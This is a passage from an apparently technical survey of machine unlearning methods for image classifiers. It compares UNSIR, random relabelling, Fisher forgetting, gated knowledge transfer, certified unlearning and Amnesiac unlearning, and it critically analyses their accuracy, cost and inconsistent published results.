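| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7 | 77.58% | 0% | 79.36% | 91.39% | 82.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 83.00% | 0% | 78.68% | 78.37% | 75.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60 | 80.31% | 0.47% | 76.96% | 83.62% | 75.51% |
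| VGGFace-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.00% | 3.00% | 80.63% | 80.42% | 72.79% |
| VGGFace-100, ResNet-18 | 60 | 80.03% | 8.62% | 81.30% | 82.66% | 79.16% |
| VGGFace-100, ViT | 1 | 74.22% | 4.81% | 91.53% | 92.45% | 82.90% |
| VGGFace-100, ViT | 20 | 91.30% | 26.00% | 91.52% | 93.70% | 85.21% |
| VGGFace-100, ViT | 60 | 91.82% | 8.48% | 90.97% | 93.35% | 87.82% |

On CIFAR-10, UNSIR reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero in all eight combinations of network and number of classes. For a ResNet-18 forgetting one class, gradient ascent did worse than UNSIR on both the forget set, with 7.44% accuracy, and the retain set, with 66.67%. UNSIR also preserved far more accuracy than Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights.

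UNSIR was less complete at removing faces. After it was used to remove 20 people from the Vision Transformer, the network still classified 26% of their photographs correctly. With 40 people, the figure was 25.10%. The impair step may have been too weak, since the learning rates for this network were only 0.0001 and 0.00002, but Tarun and colleagues did not test this.

"Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning" reports that UNSIR gets closer to the original model's retain accuracy as it forgets more classes. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR even exceeded the original model after forgetting seven classes. But the original model had to choose among ten labels, while a network that has forgotten seven only has to choose among three. The retrained model has the same advantage, and it reached 91.39%. UNSIR was 7.3 percentage points below the retrained model after forgetting one class and 8.5 points below after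 forgetting seven. For the face networks, this gap did shrink as the number of forgotten people rose from one to 60.

A network could also reveal which class it had forgotten by giving all images of that class the same wrong label. Tarun and colleagues did not find this pattern on CIFAR-10. After UNSIR, the networks' predictions for these images were spread over the retained classes, and AllCNN's predictions resembled those of a retrained model.

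Later tests of UNSIR gave conflicting results on how completely it forgets. Song and colleagues also measured 0% accuracy on forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, with 84% to 88% on the rest, but Li and colleagues measured 70.46% on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 still recognised an average of 90.53% of the photographs of a forgotten person after UNSIR.

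### Moving away from the retrained model

Similar accuracy does not mean that UNSIR leads to the retrained model's parameters. For the ResNet-18 that forgot one CIFAR-10 class, Tarun and colleagues measured the Euclidean distances between the three models:

| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and retrained | 81.96 |
| Original and UNSIR | 164.06 |
| UNSIR and retrained | 185.14 |

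The verification error was therefore more than twice as large after unlearning as before. It also rose in the other three measured cases, which covered AllCNN and the forgetting of seven classes. If the distances cover all the parameters together, UNSIR moved the ResNet-18 at nearly a right angle to the line from the original model to the retrained one, because the squares of 81.96 and 164.06 add up to almost the square of 185.14.

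Tarun and colleagues respond that many sets of parameters can count as successful unlearning, and that the retrained model is only one of them. Distance alone is weak evidence of failure, but the measurements do confirm that UNSIR finds another network that no longer gives the forgotten label, rather than retracing the training. They don't show whether that network still contains the information. Song and colleagues found that UNSIR mainly changed the final layer, which turns the features from the earlier layers into scores for the labels.

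### How much of the forgetting comes from the noise

Tarun and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to the impair step, but their tests with different learning rates suggest that the repair step can also cause much of it. The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 made to forget one CIFAR-10 class, with the repair step's learning rate fixed at 0.01.

| Learning rate of the impair step | Forget set after impair | Forget set after repair | Retain set after impair | Retain set after repair |
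|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 29.38% | 37.86% |
| 0.1 | 1.70% | 0% | 24.17% | 41.07% |
| 0.01 | 1.10% | 0% | 68.28% | 71.47% |
| 0.001 | 72.06% | 0.80% | 77.75% | 69.45% |

With the two highest rates, the impair step damaged the network so badly that one epoch of repair could not restore it. With a rate of 0.001, the impair step hardly affected the network, which still classified 72.06% of the forget set correctly. The repair step, which used no noise, then reduced this to 0.80% and also lowered accuracy on the retain set by eight points.

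The softmax gradient may explain this. On a retained image, the target for the forgotten label is zero, so every training step lowers that label's score a little. The repair data contain no images of the forgotten class to raise it again. At a high learning rate, a few dozen such steps may be enough to stop the network from using the label. The earlier training on noise may also have made this easier, but Tarun and colleagues did not run the repair step alone at the same rate to check. When they fine-tuned the network on the retain set as a separate baseline, it still recognised 24.55% of the forgotten class, but they do not state the learning rate.

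Song and colleagues ran a more direct test with their own method, which also trains on synthetic inputs for one epoch and then on retained images for another. A generator network learns to produce synthetic inputs that have a high loss for the forgotten label but do little damage to the retained classes when the classifier trains on them. They had a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class, using 10% of the retained images. The original model scored 85.82% on the forget set and 90.23% on the retain set.

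| Inputs in the first epoch | Learning rates of the two epochs | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and retained | 0.004, then 0.0004 | 0% | 87.54% |
| Synthetic and retained | 0.0004 in both | 33.15% | 88.19% |
| Synthetic only | 0.004, then 0.0004 | 0% | 60.81% |
| Retained only | 0.004, then 0.0004 | 11.30% | 77.16% |
| Retained only | 0.004 in both | 5.68% | 65.01% |
| Retained only | 0.0004 in both | 38.70% | 88.82% |

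Without synthetic inputs, raising the learning rate reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 38.70% to 11.30%. At the low rate, adding synthetic inputs reduced it only to 33.15%. Complete forgetting required both. Mixing in retained images during the first epoch then preserved most of the accuracy on the other classes. These synthetic inputs are more elaborate than UNSIR's noise, so the exact contributions may differ, but the results suggest that UNSIR's high learning rate does more than speed up the effect of the noise.

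How much damage remains also depends on how many retained images are available. With 1% of them, Tarun and colleagues' ResNet-18 ended with a retain accuracy of 34.81%. Accuracy rose to 64.45% with 10% of the images and 74.03% with 60%. Most of the recovery happens in the first repair epoch, though more epochs can improve the result a little.

### Repeating the steps

Since one round of UNSIR did not completely remove a person from the ResNet-18 for faces, Tarun and colleagues tried several sequences of steps. Their table gives a starting accuracy of 80.63% on the forget set and 94% on the retain set. The main results have these two figures the other way round, so they appear to have swapped them in this table. The later figures agree with the main results:

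| Steps so far | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Impair | 2% | 53% |
| Impair, repair | 3% | 72.79% |
| Impair, impair | 0% | 49.05% |
| Impair, impair, repair | 3% | 72.50% |
| Impair, repair, impair, repair | 0% | 70.86% |

Two impair steps in a row reduced accuracy on the person's photographs to zero, but the following repair step brought it back to 3%. The repair data contained only other people's faces, so the network must still have had some ability to recognise the person. Two full rounds of impair and repair left accuracy on the person's photographs at zero, but accuracy on the retain set was about two points lower than after one round. A developer in the zero-glance setting would not know that the second round was necessary, because checking requires the deleted photographs.

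Tarun and colleagues also had an AllCNN forget three CIFAR-10 classes one after another, as might happen when requests arrive at different times. They report that its performance did not deteriorate much.

### No guarantee, and only whole classes

UNSIR gives no mathematical limit on how much information about the forgotten class remains in the network. Tarun and colleagues rely on experiments instead, including measuring how long the network takes to relearn the class, and acknowledge that highly sensitive uses may require a formal guarantee. They also did not study adaptive attackers, who design attacks around their knowledge of the method. Such an attacker might look for inputs resembling the noise that the network now associates with the forgotten label. UNSIR is faster than retraining, but retraining usually gives higher accuracy on the retained classes.

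UNSIR can forget only whole classes, because the class label is the only information it uses about the forget set. Tarun and colleagues note that a developer could in theory make noise for particular examples, but only by using those examples, which would break the zero-glance rule.

*Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning with Data Augmentation* adapts UNSIR in this way, optimising the noise to differ as much as possible from the forget images. The results varied widely between tasks and networks. On a data set for estimating age from faces, test accuracy fell from 59.84% to 32.42% for one network and from 57.89% to 50.10% for another. On a data set of celebrity attributes, accuracy hardly changed for either network. The study's forgetting score, where lower is better, improved from 0.0361 to 0.0269 for the first network but worsened from 0.0236 to 0.0316 for the second.

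## Noise in labels, in weights and in place of missing data

UNSIR puts its noise in the network's inputs. Other methods put noise in the labels or the weights, or use noise to replace every image the developer no longer has.

| Method | Where the noise goes | Data the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | Labels of the forget set | Forget set and retain set |
| Fisher forgetting | Weights | Retain set |
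| Noise injection with fine-tuning | Weights | Retain set |
| Error-minimising and error-maximising noise | Inputs that replace all images | None |
| Gated knowledge transfer | Inputs to a generator that replaces all images | None |

### Wrong labels for the forget set

Graves and colleagues call their second method "Unlearning", though "random relabelling" describes it better. To forget a class, the developer gives each of its images a random wrong label and trains the network further on the whole data set. To forget single images, the developer removes them from the data and adds a few copies of each with random wrong labels. The method needs no log, but the developer has to keep the forget set until the training ends. Graves and colleagues think the law permits this, because the GDPR allows organisations up to a month to erase data.

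With relabelling, accuracy on the forgotten MNIST digit fell almost at once. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class was very low within two epochs and close to zero after five. Accuracy on the other classes stayed high throughout without the fine-tuning that subtraction needs, so Graves and colleagues prefer relabelling for large deletions.

They also ran a membership inference attack on single CIFAR-100 images. Before unlearning, the attack identified 97.5% of the targeted images as training data. It identified none after one epoch of relabelling, compared with 9.2% after one epoch of continued training on the retain set.

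But training on random labels does not make the network's outputs match those of a retrained model. If an image's label is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones, the network minimizes cross-entropy loss by giving each wrong label a probability of $1/(K-1)$ and the correct label zero. With ten classes, it learns to give each wrong label a probability of one ninth. A network trained without any labelled cats might instead classify most cats as dogs with fairly high confidence.

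In experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, relabelling left the network about as uncertain about the forgotten images as if it were guessing, unlike a retrained network. An attacker could use this unusual uncertainty to identify the forgotten images. The researchers call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide the images makes them more noticeable.

Relabelling was also much less effective on part of a class than on a whole class. When Golatkar and colleagues relabelled 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class, the network still classified all of them correctly. When they relabelled the whole class, the network's error on it rose to 88.1%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten labels. However, the network could quickly relearn the class.

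### Noise in the weights

The simplest way to add noise to the weights is to draw a random number for each one from the same normal distribution and add it. Golatkar and colleagues point out that adding enough noise to both the original model and a retrained one would make them indistinguishable, but also useless.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows how little noise a network can tolerate. It tested eight noise levels on each of five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the lowest level that reduced accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

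| Network | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.20% | 31.68% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 76.96% | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.48% | 41.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.74% | 40.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.80% | 19.68% |

These figures come from one random seed, with no fine-tuning afterwards. The experiment also did not measure whether the noise removed anything in particular.

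Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues introduced, adds more noise to the weights that matter less for the retain set. To see how it sets the amount, consider a single weight. Suppose the original and retrained models differ in this weight by a typical amount $\sigma_h$, and the loss on the retain set has curvature $b$. Noise with standard deviation $s$ raises the expected retain loss by $bs^2/2$. If both models receive this noise, the KL divergence between them is about $\sigma_h^2/(2s^2)$, so more noise makes them harder to tell apart. The developer minimises

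$$\frac{b s^2}{2} + \lambda \frac{\sigma_h^2}{2 s^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \left(\frac{\lambda \sigma_h^2}{b}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of forgetting relative to accuracy.

Computing the curvature for every pair of weights in a deep network would take too much computation. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, $F$. For each weight, this is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label, using retained images and labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The unlearning step is then

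$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta + (\lambda \sigma_h^2)^{1/4} F^{-1/4} n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

If one weight has a Fisher value of 16 and another has 0.0001, the factors $F^{-1/4}$ are 0.5 and 10, so the second weight receives 20 times as much noise. Golatkar and colleagues found in their experiments that an exponent of −1/2 worked better, which would raise the ratio to 400.

The full version of their method first moves the weights towards those of the retrained model, using the curvature of the retain loss. Fisher forgetting omits this step because the diagonal of $F$ was too rough an approximation for it. It therefore centres the noise on the original weights and relies on the retrained weights being close to them. To make this more likely, Golatkar and colleagues pretrained their networks on CIFAR-100, so that the original and retrained models started training on CIFAR-10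 from the same weights. An All-CNN that forgot one CIFAR-10 class in this way misclassified all the forgotten images but only 2.6% of the retained ones.

Fisher forgetting did much worse in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, but a ResNet-18's accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 77.86% to 10.85%, which is about what guessing among nine classes would give. For an AllCNN, the retain accuracy was 7.61%. Fisher forgetting also took more than two hours on the ResNet-18, while retraining took about ten minutes. The lack of pre-training may explain the damage, but Golatkar and colleagues also used smaller networks, and nobody varied pre-training and network size separately.

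### Adding noise and training again

A developer can also add a lot of noise and then repair the network, instead of choosing the noise carefully. Several entrants did this in a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The 1,121 teams tried to make a ResNet-18 trained to sort faces by age forget some of the people in its training data. The forget set was about 2% of that data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven of the eight highest-ranked entries.

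Seif Eddine Achour's entry added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the convolutional weights and fine-tuned the network on the retain set for four epochs, adding more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005, before the last epoch. The first noise level was 600 times the one that removed most of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the table. The networks differ, but the entry clearly depended on the fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, accuracy was high on the retain set but low on the test set, so the network had relearned the retained faces better than it had recovered its accuracy on new ones.

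Jiaxi Sun's entry spread the noise over several rounds. It first replaced the final layer's weights with random ones. In each round, it added noise to randomly selected layers and then fine-tuned those layers for an epoch. It finished with a few epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

Noise may have helped these entries by making their unlearned models more varied, which is unrelated to forgetting. The competition compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, but the unlearned models all started from one original model. A method without much randomness would turn that model into 512 similar ones, while retraining produces a wider range. Triantafillou and colleagues found that this set-up underestimated an entry that added no noise. When they started from many original models instead, that entry's score rose.

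In the bachelor's thesis *Challenging Forgets in Tabular Neural Networks*, Mittal (2026) added four kinds of noise to the weights of a network that uses a table of personal data to predict whether people have a high income. On three forget sets with a roughly even mix of incomes, accuracy after unlearning was between 59% and 67%. On a set of only high-earning professionals, it was between 14% and 23%, but a retrained network also scored 16%. The original network had apparently memorised these unusual cases, so the large drop in accuracy was correct.

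Mittal concludes that the mix of classes in the forget set matters more than the type of noise. The experiment cannot fully support this, because the high earners were also the only group selected by their position in the data, and unusual examples may be hard for a retrained network whatever their class.

### Replacing the retained images too

UNSIR still needs some retained images for its impair and repair steps. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022), Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues considered a developer who has the trained network but none of its training data. They proposed two methods, which later papers sometimes confuse. Li and colleagues, for example, describe the first under the name of the second.

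The first method extends UNSIR. For the forgotten class, the developer makes error-maximising noise as before. For each retained class $i$, the developer makes error-minimising noise by solving the opposite problem:

$$\min_{N_i} L(\theta; N_i, i)$$

The result is an input that the frozen original model confidently assigns to class $i$. The developer uses this input in place of real images of the class while training the network on the error-maximising noise. Chundawat and colleagues left out the repair step because, without real images, it did not improve accuracy on the retain set.

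Error-minimising noise was a poor replacement for real images. An AllCNN that forgot one CIFAR-10 class kept only 20.48% accuracy on the others. One likely reason is that many inputs can have a low loss without looking like a real photograph, so the network can keep classifying the noise correctly while losing the features it needs for real images. The noise also has little effect at first, because the loss gradient is close to zero on inputs the network already classifies confidently.

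The second method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT), trains a new network instead of repairing the old one. The original model acts as a teacher, and a student with the same architecture starts from random weights. The method repeats these steps:

1. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial images. Its training objective is to make the outputs of the teacher and the student differ as much as possible, which produces images from which the student can still learn.
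2. A filter discards every image to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.01 or more for a forgotten class.
3. The student trains on the remaining images to match the teacher's output probabilities and the pattern of activity in some of its inner layers.

If the teacher gives three artificial images probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.004 for the forgotten class, only the third image reaches the student. The table compares the two methods when they forget one class, and GKT's accuracy on that class was zero in every row.

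| Data and network | Retain set: original | Retain set: noise pair | Forget set: noise pair | Retain set: GKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 84.05% | 20.48% | 5.11% | 81.97% |
| SVHN, AllCNN | 94.52% | 72.92% | 42.32% | 92.43% |
| MNIST, AllCNN | 97.84% | 10.57% | 0% | 97.12% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 59.80% | 55.32% | 23.98% | 41.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet9 | 84.83% | 10.85% | 0% | 56.83% |
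| SVHN, ResNet9 | 82.76% | 53.75% | 49.65% | 39.44% |

GKT came close to the original model with AllCNN but lost a large part of the retain accuracy in the last three rows. It also depends heavily on the filter's threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the generator stopped producing images that passed the filter after about 1,750 epochs, so the student stopped learning. At 0.5, training was unstable and the student never came close to the target accuracy.

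If training runs too long, the student network can start to recognise the forgotten class. Once the student has learned most of what it can from the teacher about the retained classes, the two networks differ mainly on the forgotten one. The generator then produces more images related to that class, and enough information can pass the filter for the student to learn it. With AllCNN on MNIST, this happened after about 250 epochs. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024) describes a related problem, in which the filter discards more and more of the generator's images, and proposes training the generator to avoid the forgotten class.

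Chundawat and colleagues kept the version of the student with the highest retain accuracy among those with zero accuracy on the forgotten class. They measured both accuracies on real images, which a developer without any data could not do. The filter checks only the teacher's output, but the student also copies some of the teacher's internal activations, which the forgotten images helped shape.

### Damaging noise and calibrated noise

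All the methods so far except Fisher forgetting choose their noise for its effect on the network's answers. Certified unlearning, such as rewinding with noise, instead uses noise to hide how a model differs from a retrained one. In the example with one parameter, the original model ended at 3.75 and the retrained one at 1.50. Suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise to both values, and an observer sees one result and has to guess which model it came from. The observer's best strategy is to guess the original if the result is above the midpoint, 2.625.

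| Standard deviation of the noise | KL divergence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 87% |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 22.5 | 0.005 | 52% |

With the most noise, the observer does hardly better than chance. The noise hides the gap between the original and retrained models without narrowing it, because the original model's average is still 3.75. A parameter with that much noise is useless for prediction.

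As with rewinding, the guarantee depends on a limit on the gap. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) sets the amount of noise according to the largest gap possible for the data that actually remain. Neither random relabelling nor UNSIR has such a limit, so neither can carry a guarantee.

Triantafillou and colleagues note that the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of approximate methods are generally unknown, so they estimated $\varepsilon$ by attacking the models. Such an estimate can only give a lower bound on how much a method leaks, because a better attack could reveal more.

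Fisher forgetting lies between the two kinds. Its formula is derived by trying to make two distributions similar, and Golatkar and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the information left after forgetting. For the All-CNN that forgot a CIFAR-10 class, the limit was about 458,000 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. In the one-parameter example, 18 nats would let the observer guess correctly 99.9% of the time. The limit therefore guarantees almost nothing in this case, and calculating it required the retrained model.

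*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a guarantee without estimating the gap. The developer fine-tunes the network on the retain set. In one version, after each step, the developer scales the parameter vector down to length $C$ if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise. Two models within this limit are at most $2C$ apart, however strongly the forget set influenced one of them. Hiding a gap of $2C$ in a single step with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ would take noise of about $9.7C$ in every parameter, which would make the network useless. Spreading the noise over many steps lets the developer add less at the start, and fine-tuning between steps can repair some of the damage.

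Accuracy can still collapse, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes preventing this by adding the noise to different parts of the parameter space in turn. Its guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning, so it does not ensure a match with an ordinary retrained model.

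Repeated requests make calibration harder because an observer may compare the models a company releases after each one. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses a method that keeps the earlier noise and adds more for each release. If the gap to the retrained model was 0.50 after the first request and 0.53 after the second, the new noise only has to hide the change of 0.03.

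## Cost, stability and damage in independent comparisons

Amnesiac unlearning does most of its work during training, by logging parameter updates. UNSIR needs no preparation, so it does all of its work after a deletion request. The papers that introduced the two methods used different networks and settings, so their figures are hard to compare.

### The size of the log

When Li and colleagues ran Amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, the log of updates took up 427.99 GB. They used the version of ResNet-18 for small images, which has about 11.2 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each update takes up about 44.7 MB, so the log held roughly 9,600 updates. With their batches of 256, an epoch has 196 updates, so the log covered nearly all of the 50 epochs for which they trained this network. They trained the original model for 200 epochs but lacked the storage to log a run that long, which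 would have needed about 1.75 TB.

Graves and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that storage usually costs less than retraining. That is doubtful for a network this small. Tarun and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs in 617 seconds on a V100, the same type of processor that Li and colleagues used. At that speed, 50 epochs would take about 13 minutes, and few developers would keep 428 GB of records to avoid that.

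Retraining a larger network takes much more computation, but the log also takes much more storage. One update of a language model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB at four bytes per parameter. A log of 9,600 updates would need about 270 TB, and a training run of 500,000 steps would need 14,000 TB. Storing each number in two bytes would only halve these figures. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the method as impractical for large language models and states that there is no known implementation for one.

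*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* describes a log with one summed entry per fixed batch, which would shrink the 428 GB to about 9 GB. It would not save space for a language model that passes through its training data only once, because each batch would have only one update. With batches of 64, deleting 1,000 of the 50,000 images would affect 73% of the updates instead of 99.4%, but the log would be four times as large.

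### Time after a request

Tarun and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for generating UNSIR's noise, 1.70 for the impair step and 1.13 for the repair step, a total of 3.93 seconds. Retraining took 617 seconds, about 157 times as long. They report that UNSIR is 154 times faster than retraining, which matches a total rounded up to four seconds, and 1,875 times faster than Fisher forgetting. But in the same discussion they also claim that UNSIR is 1,250 times faster than retraining and 125 times faster than Fisher forgetting. That would make Fisher forgetting ten times as fast as retraining, although in their test it took about twelve times as long. The second pair of factors is therefore wrong, or at least does not describe this experiment.

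Later measurements support the smaller factor. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) timed UNSIR at 5.1 seconds on CIFAR-10 and retraining at 485 seconds, a factor of 95. On CIFAR-100, UNSIR took 7.8 seconds and retraining took 701, a factor of 90. Li and colleagues found that UNSIR took 0.008 of the retraining time, a factor of 125. Generating noise takes longer when there are more classes to forget, so UNSIR saves somewhat less in those cases.

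Li and colleagues found that Amnesiac unlearning took 0.39 of the retraining time, although subtracting logged updates requires no training. They fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs after the subtraction. Two other methods in their comparison also used 20 epochs of fine-tuning but took only 0.06 and 0.08 of the retraining time. The difference could come from reading 428 GB off a disk, or from comparing Amnesiac unlearning with a retraining run of 50 epochs, since 20 epochs are 0.40 of 50.

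*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports that "Amnesiac" took 760 seconds on CIFAR-10, where one epoch of training took 175 seconds. NegGrad+, which trains on both the forget set and the retain set, took 762 seconds. The Amnesiac figure cannot be the time for subtraction alone. It could be the time for subtraction followed by about four epochs of fine-tuning, or for random relabelling, which Graves and colleagues introduced in the same paper as subtraction and which other researchers may also call "Amnesiac".

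### Twenty-three methods on the same network

Li and colleagues built their comparison because results from different papers were hard to reconcile. They examined 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found code for only 57.1% of them. Half of the published code came with incomplete instructions. They then ran 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA, on a ResNet-18 with a test accuracy of 93.24%. They used the settings from each method's original paper without tuning them for the new network.

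They tested six kinds of forget set: part of one class, a random sample from all classes, a whole class, the 1,000 images on which the original model had the lowest loss, the 1,000 on which it had the highest, and a set of poisoned images. For the first five, the table compares Amnesiac unlearning with retraining.

| Forget set | Forget set: retrained | Forget set: Amnesiac | Test set: retrained | Test set: Amnesiac |
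|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images of one class | 93.40% | 67.80% | 93.03% | 69.00% |
| 1,000 images from all classes | 90.10% | 69.32% | 92.93% | 69.70% |
| All 5,000 images of one class | 0% | 0% | 84.15% | 57.67% |
| 1,000 images with the lowest loss | 93.10% | 40.40% | 92.82% | 68.86% |
| 1,000 images with the highest loss | 67.30% | 44.80% | 92.75% | 69.36% |

Test accuracy after Amnesiac unlearning was between 68.86% and 69.70% for all four forget sets of 1,000 images. The choice of images hardly mattered, probably because random batches of 256 spread any 1,000 images over nearly every update. Subtracting those updates would then have returned the network almost to its random starting parameters each time, so the 69% would mainly measure the effect of the 20 epochs of fine-tuning that followed.

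Li and colleagues attribute the damage to subtracting the updates of so many batches. The shorter training may also have contributed, which cannot be ruled out because they do not report the accuracy of the 50-epoch network before unlearning. When they varied the number of deleted images, accuracy changed much more with Amnesiac unlearning than with most other methods. But even their smallest forget set had 100 images, which would appear in about 40% of the batches. Graves and colleagues recommend the method for small requests and could remove 1% of batches without much damage. With batches of 256, that corresponds to one or two images, so the comparison does not test requests of the size they recommend.

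In the poisoning tests, Li and colleagues swapped the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 images between pairs of classes. Amnesiac unlearning stopped the network from repeating the wrong labels, but again reduced its test accuracy. Several other methods, including SCRUB and single-gradient unlearning, removed the wrong labels without this loss.

UNSIR and GKT can remove only whole classes, so Li and colleagues tested them only on that task. They repeated the class-removal test with MobileViT, a small Vision Transformer, on 50 classes of photographs from TinyImageNet. The next table also includes SalUn, which assigns random labels to the forget set but changes only the weights that matter most for it.

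| Method | Time relative to retraining | CIFAR-10: test set | CIFAR-10: forget set | TinyImageNet: test set | TinyImageNet: forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 93.24% | 100% | 59.88% | 100% |
| Retraining | 1 | 84.15% | 0% | 57.48% | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.39 | 57.67% | 0% | 24.60% | 0% |
| UNSIR | 0.008 | 89.21% | 70.46% | 58.84% | 100% |
| GKT | 0.199 | 9.80% | 0% | 3.40% | 0% |
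| Single-gradient | 0.04 | 83.41% | 0% | 59.48% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 83.58% | 0% | 59.76% | 100% |
| SSD | 0.008 | 83.81% | 0% | 8.84% | 0% |
| SalUn | 0.08 | 84.33% | 3.48% | 55.24% | 2.80% |

UNSIR's test accuracy of 89.21% on CIFAR-10, the highest of the unlearning methods in the table, is largely a sign that it failed to remove the class. A network that has forgotten the class can score at most 90%, and the retrained network scored 84.15%. If UNSIR's network did as well as the retrained one on the nine retained classes, it still recognised about half of the test images of the class it was supposed to forget. On TinyImageNet, UNSIR barely changed the network.

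GKT's score on CIFAR-10 is what guessing among the nine remaining classes would give. Li and colleagues describe GKT as the method with two kinds of noise, so it is unclear which of Chundawat and colleagues' two methods they ran. But their run took a fifth as long as retraining, which suggests that they trained a new student network, as GKT requires.

Other methods were unreliable too. SCRUB and single-gradient unlearning worked on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on TinyImageNet, and SSD ruined the network on TinyImageNet. Of the unlearning methods in the table, only SalUn came close to retraining on both datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods failed on TinyImageNet because the network had fitted its training data so well that the gradients were almost zero.

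### Why results for the same method differ

Four studies that ran UNSIR on CIFAR-10 reached very different accuracies:

| Study | Retain set: original model | Retain set: UNSIR | Forget set: UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun and colleagues | 77.86% | 71.06% | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | 90.23% | 84% to 88% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 70.46% |
| Yong and colleagues | 98.35% | 27.55% | 0% |

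The last row comes from *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), in which Yong, Ong and Chan made a ResNet-18 forget one class. UNSIR was too weak in the test by Li and colleagues and far too strong in this one. Tarun and colleagues saw similar extremes when they varied the learning rate of the impair step. A rate of 0.001 hardly affected the network, while 0.1 ruined it.

A learning rate that works for one network may be wrong for another. In the impair step, Tarun and colleagues used 0.02 for networks they had trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For a pre-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they used 0.01 in the last layer and 0.0001 in the others. A developer who used 0.02 throughout the pre-trained network would be training every layer but the last at 200 times their rate.

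The accuracy of the original model may also matter. Part of UNSIR's forgetting comes from training on the retained images, which lowers the forgotten label's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the forgotten label can have up to 0.20, but at 0.999 it can have at most 0.001, and the effect almost disappears. Li and colleagues' network had fitted its training images perfectly, so UNSIR may have lost much of its effect. But Yong and colleagues' original model was also very accurate, and UNSIR damaged it badly, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

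A longer repair step might also have brought the forgotten class back. Tarun and colleagues used one epoch. Li and colleagues describe the repair as lasting "a few epochs", but its run time was equivalent to only 1.6 epochs of ordinary training. If they repaired the network on a fifth of the retained images, as Tarun and colleagues did, there was time for a few short epochs but not for a long repair. Tarun and colleagues tested different learning rates on one of their networks, but the four studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered most.

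UNSIR's results also vary with the data and the task. Song and colleagues measured only 64% to 68% accuracy on the retained data in one of their three data sets, although accuracy on the forgotten classes was still zero. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification*, accuracy on the forgotten class was 43.99% in one setting and zero in another. In *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning with Data Augmentation*, the version of UNSIR for single examples made forgetting worse for a network that classified celebrity faces as young or old. The forgetting score, where lower is better, rose from 0.0462 for the original model to 0.0663 after UNSIR, compared with 0.0145 after retraining.

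In the same study, the effect of gradient ascent (NegGrad) can depend heavily on the network. When the task was estimating age from faces, NegGrad left one network's test accuracy at 60.10%, slightly above its original 59.84%, but reduced another's from 57.89% to 18.90%. In one NegGrad run, accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps, whereas accuracy under UNSIR only fluctuated.

Results for Amnesiac unlearning differ just as much. Li and colleagues measured a retain accuracy of 65.09% after forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, while Yong and colleagues measured 97.87%. As with the run times, Yong and colleagues may have used "Amnesiac" to mean random relabelling rather than subtraction. Even if both studies used subtraction, they may have fine-tuned the network for different lengths of time. Without those details, a developer cannot tell whether the higher accuracy comes from the method or from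 the training that followed it.

### One request after another

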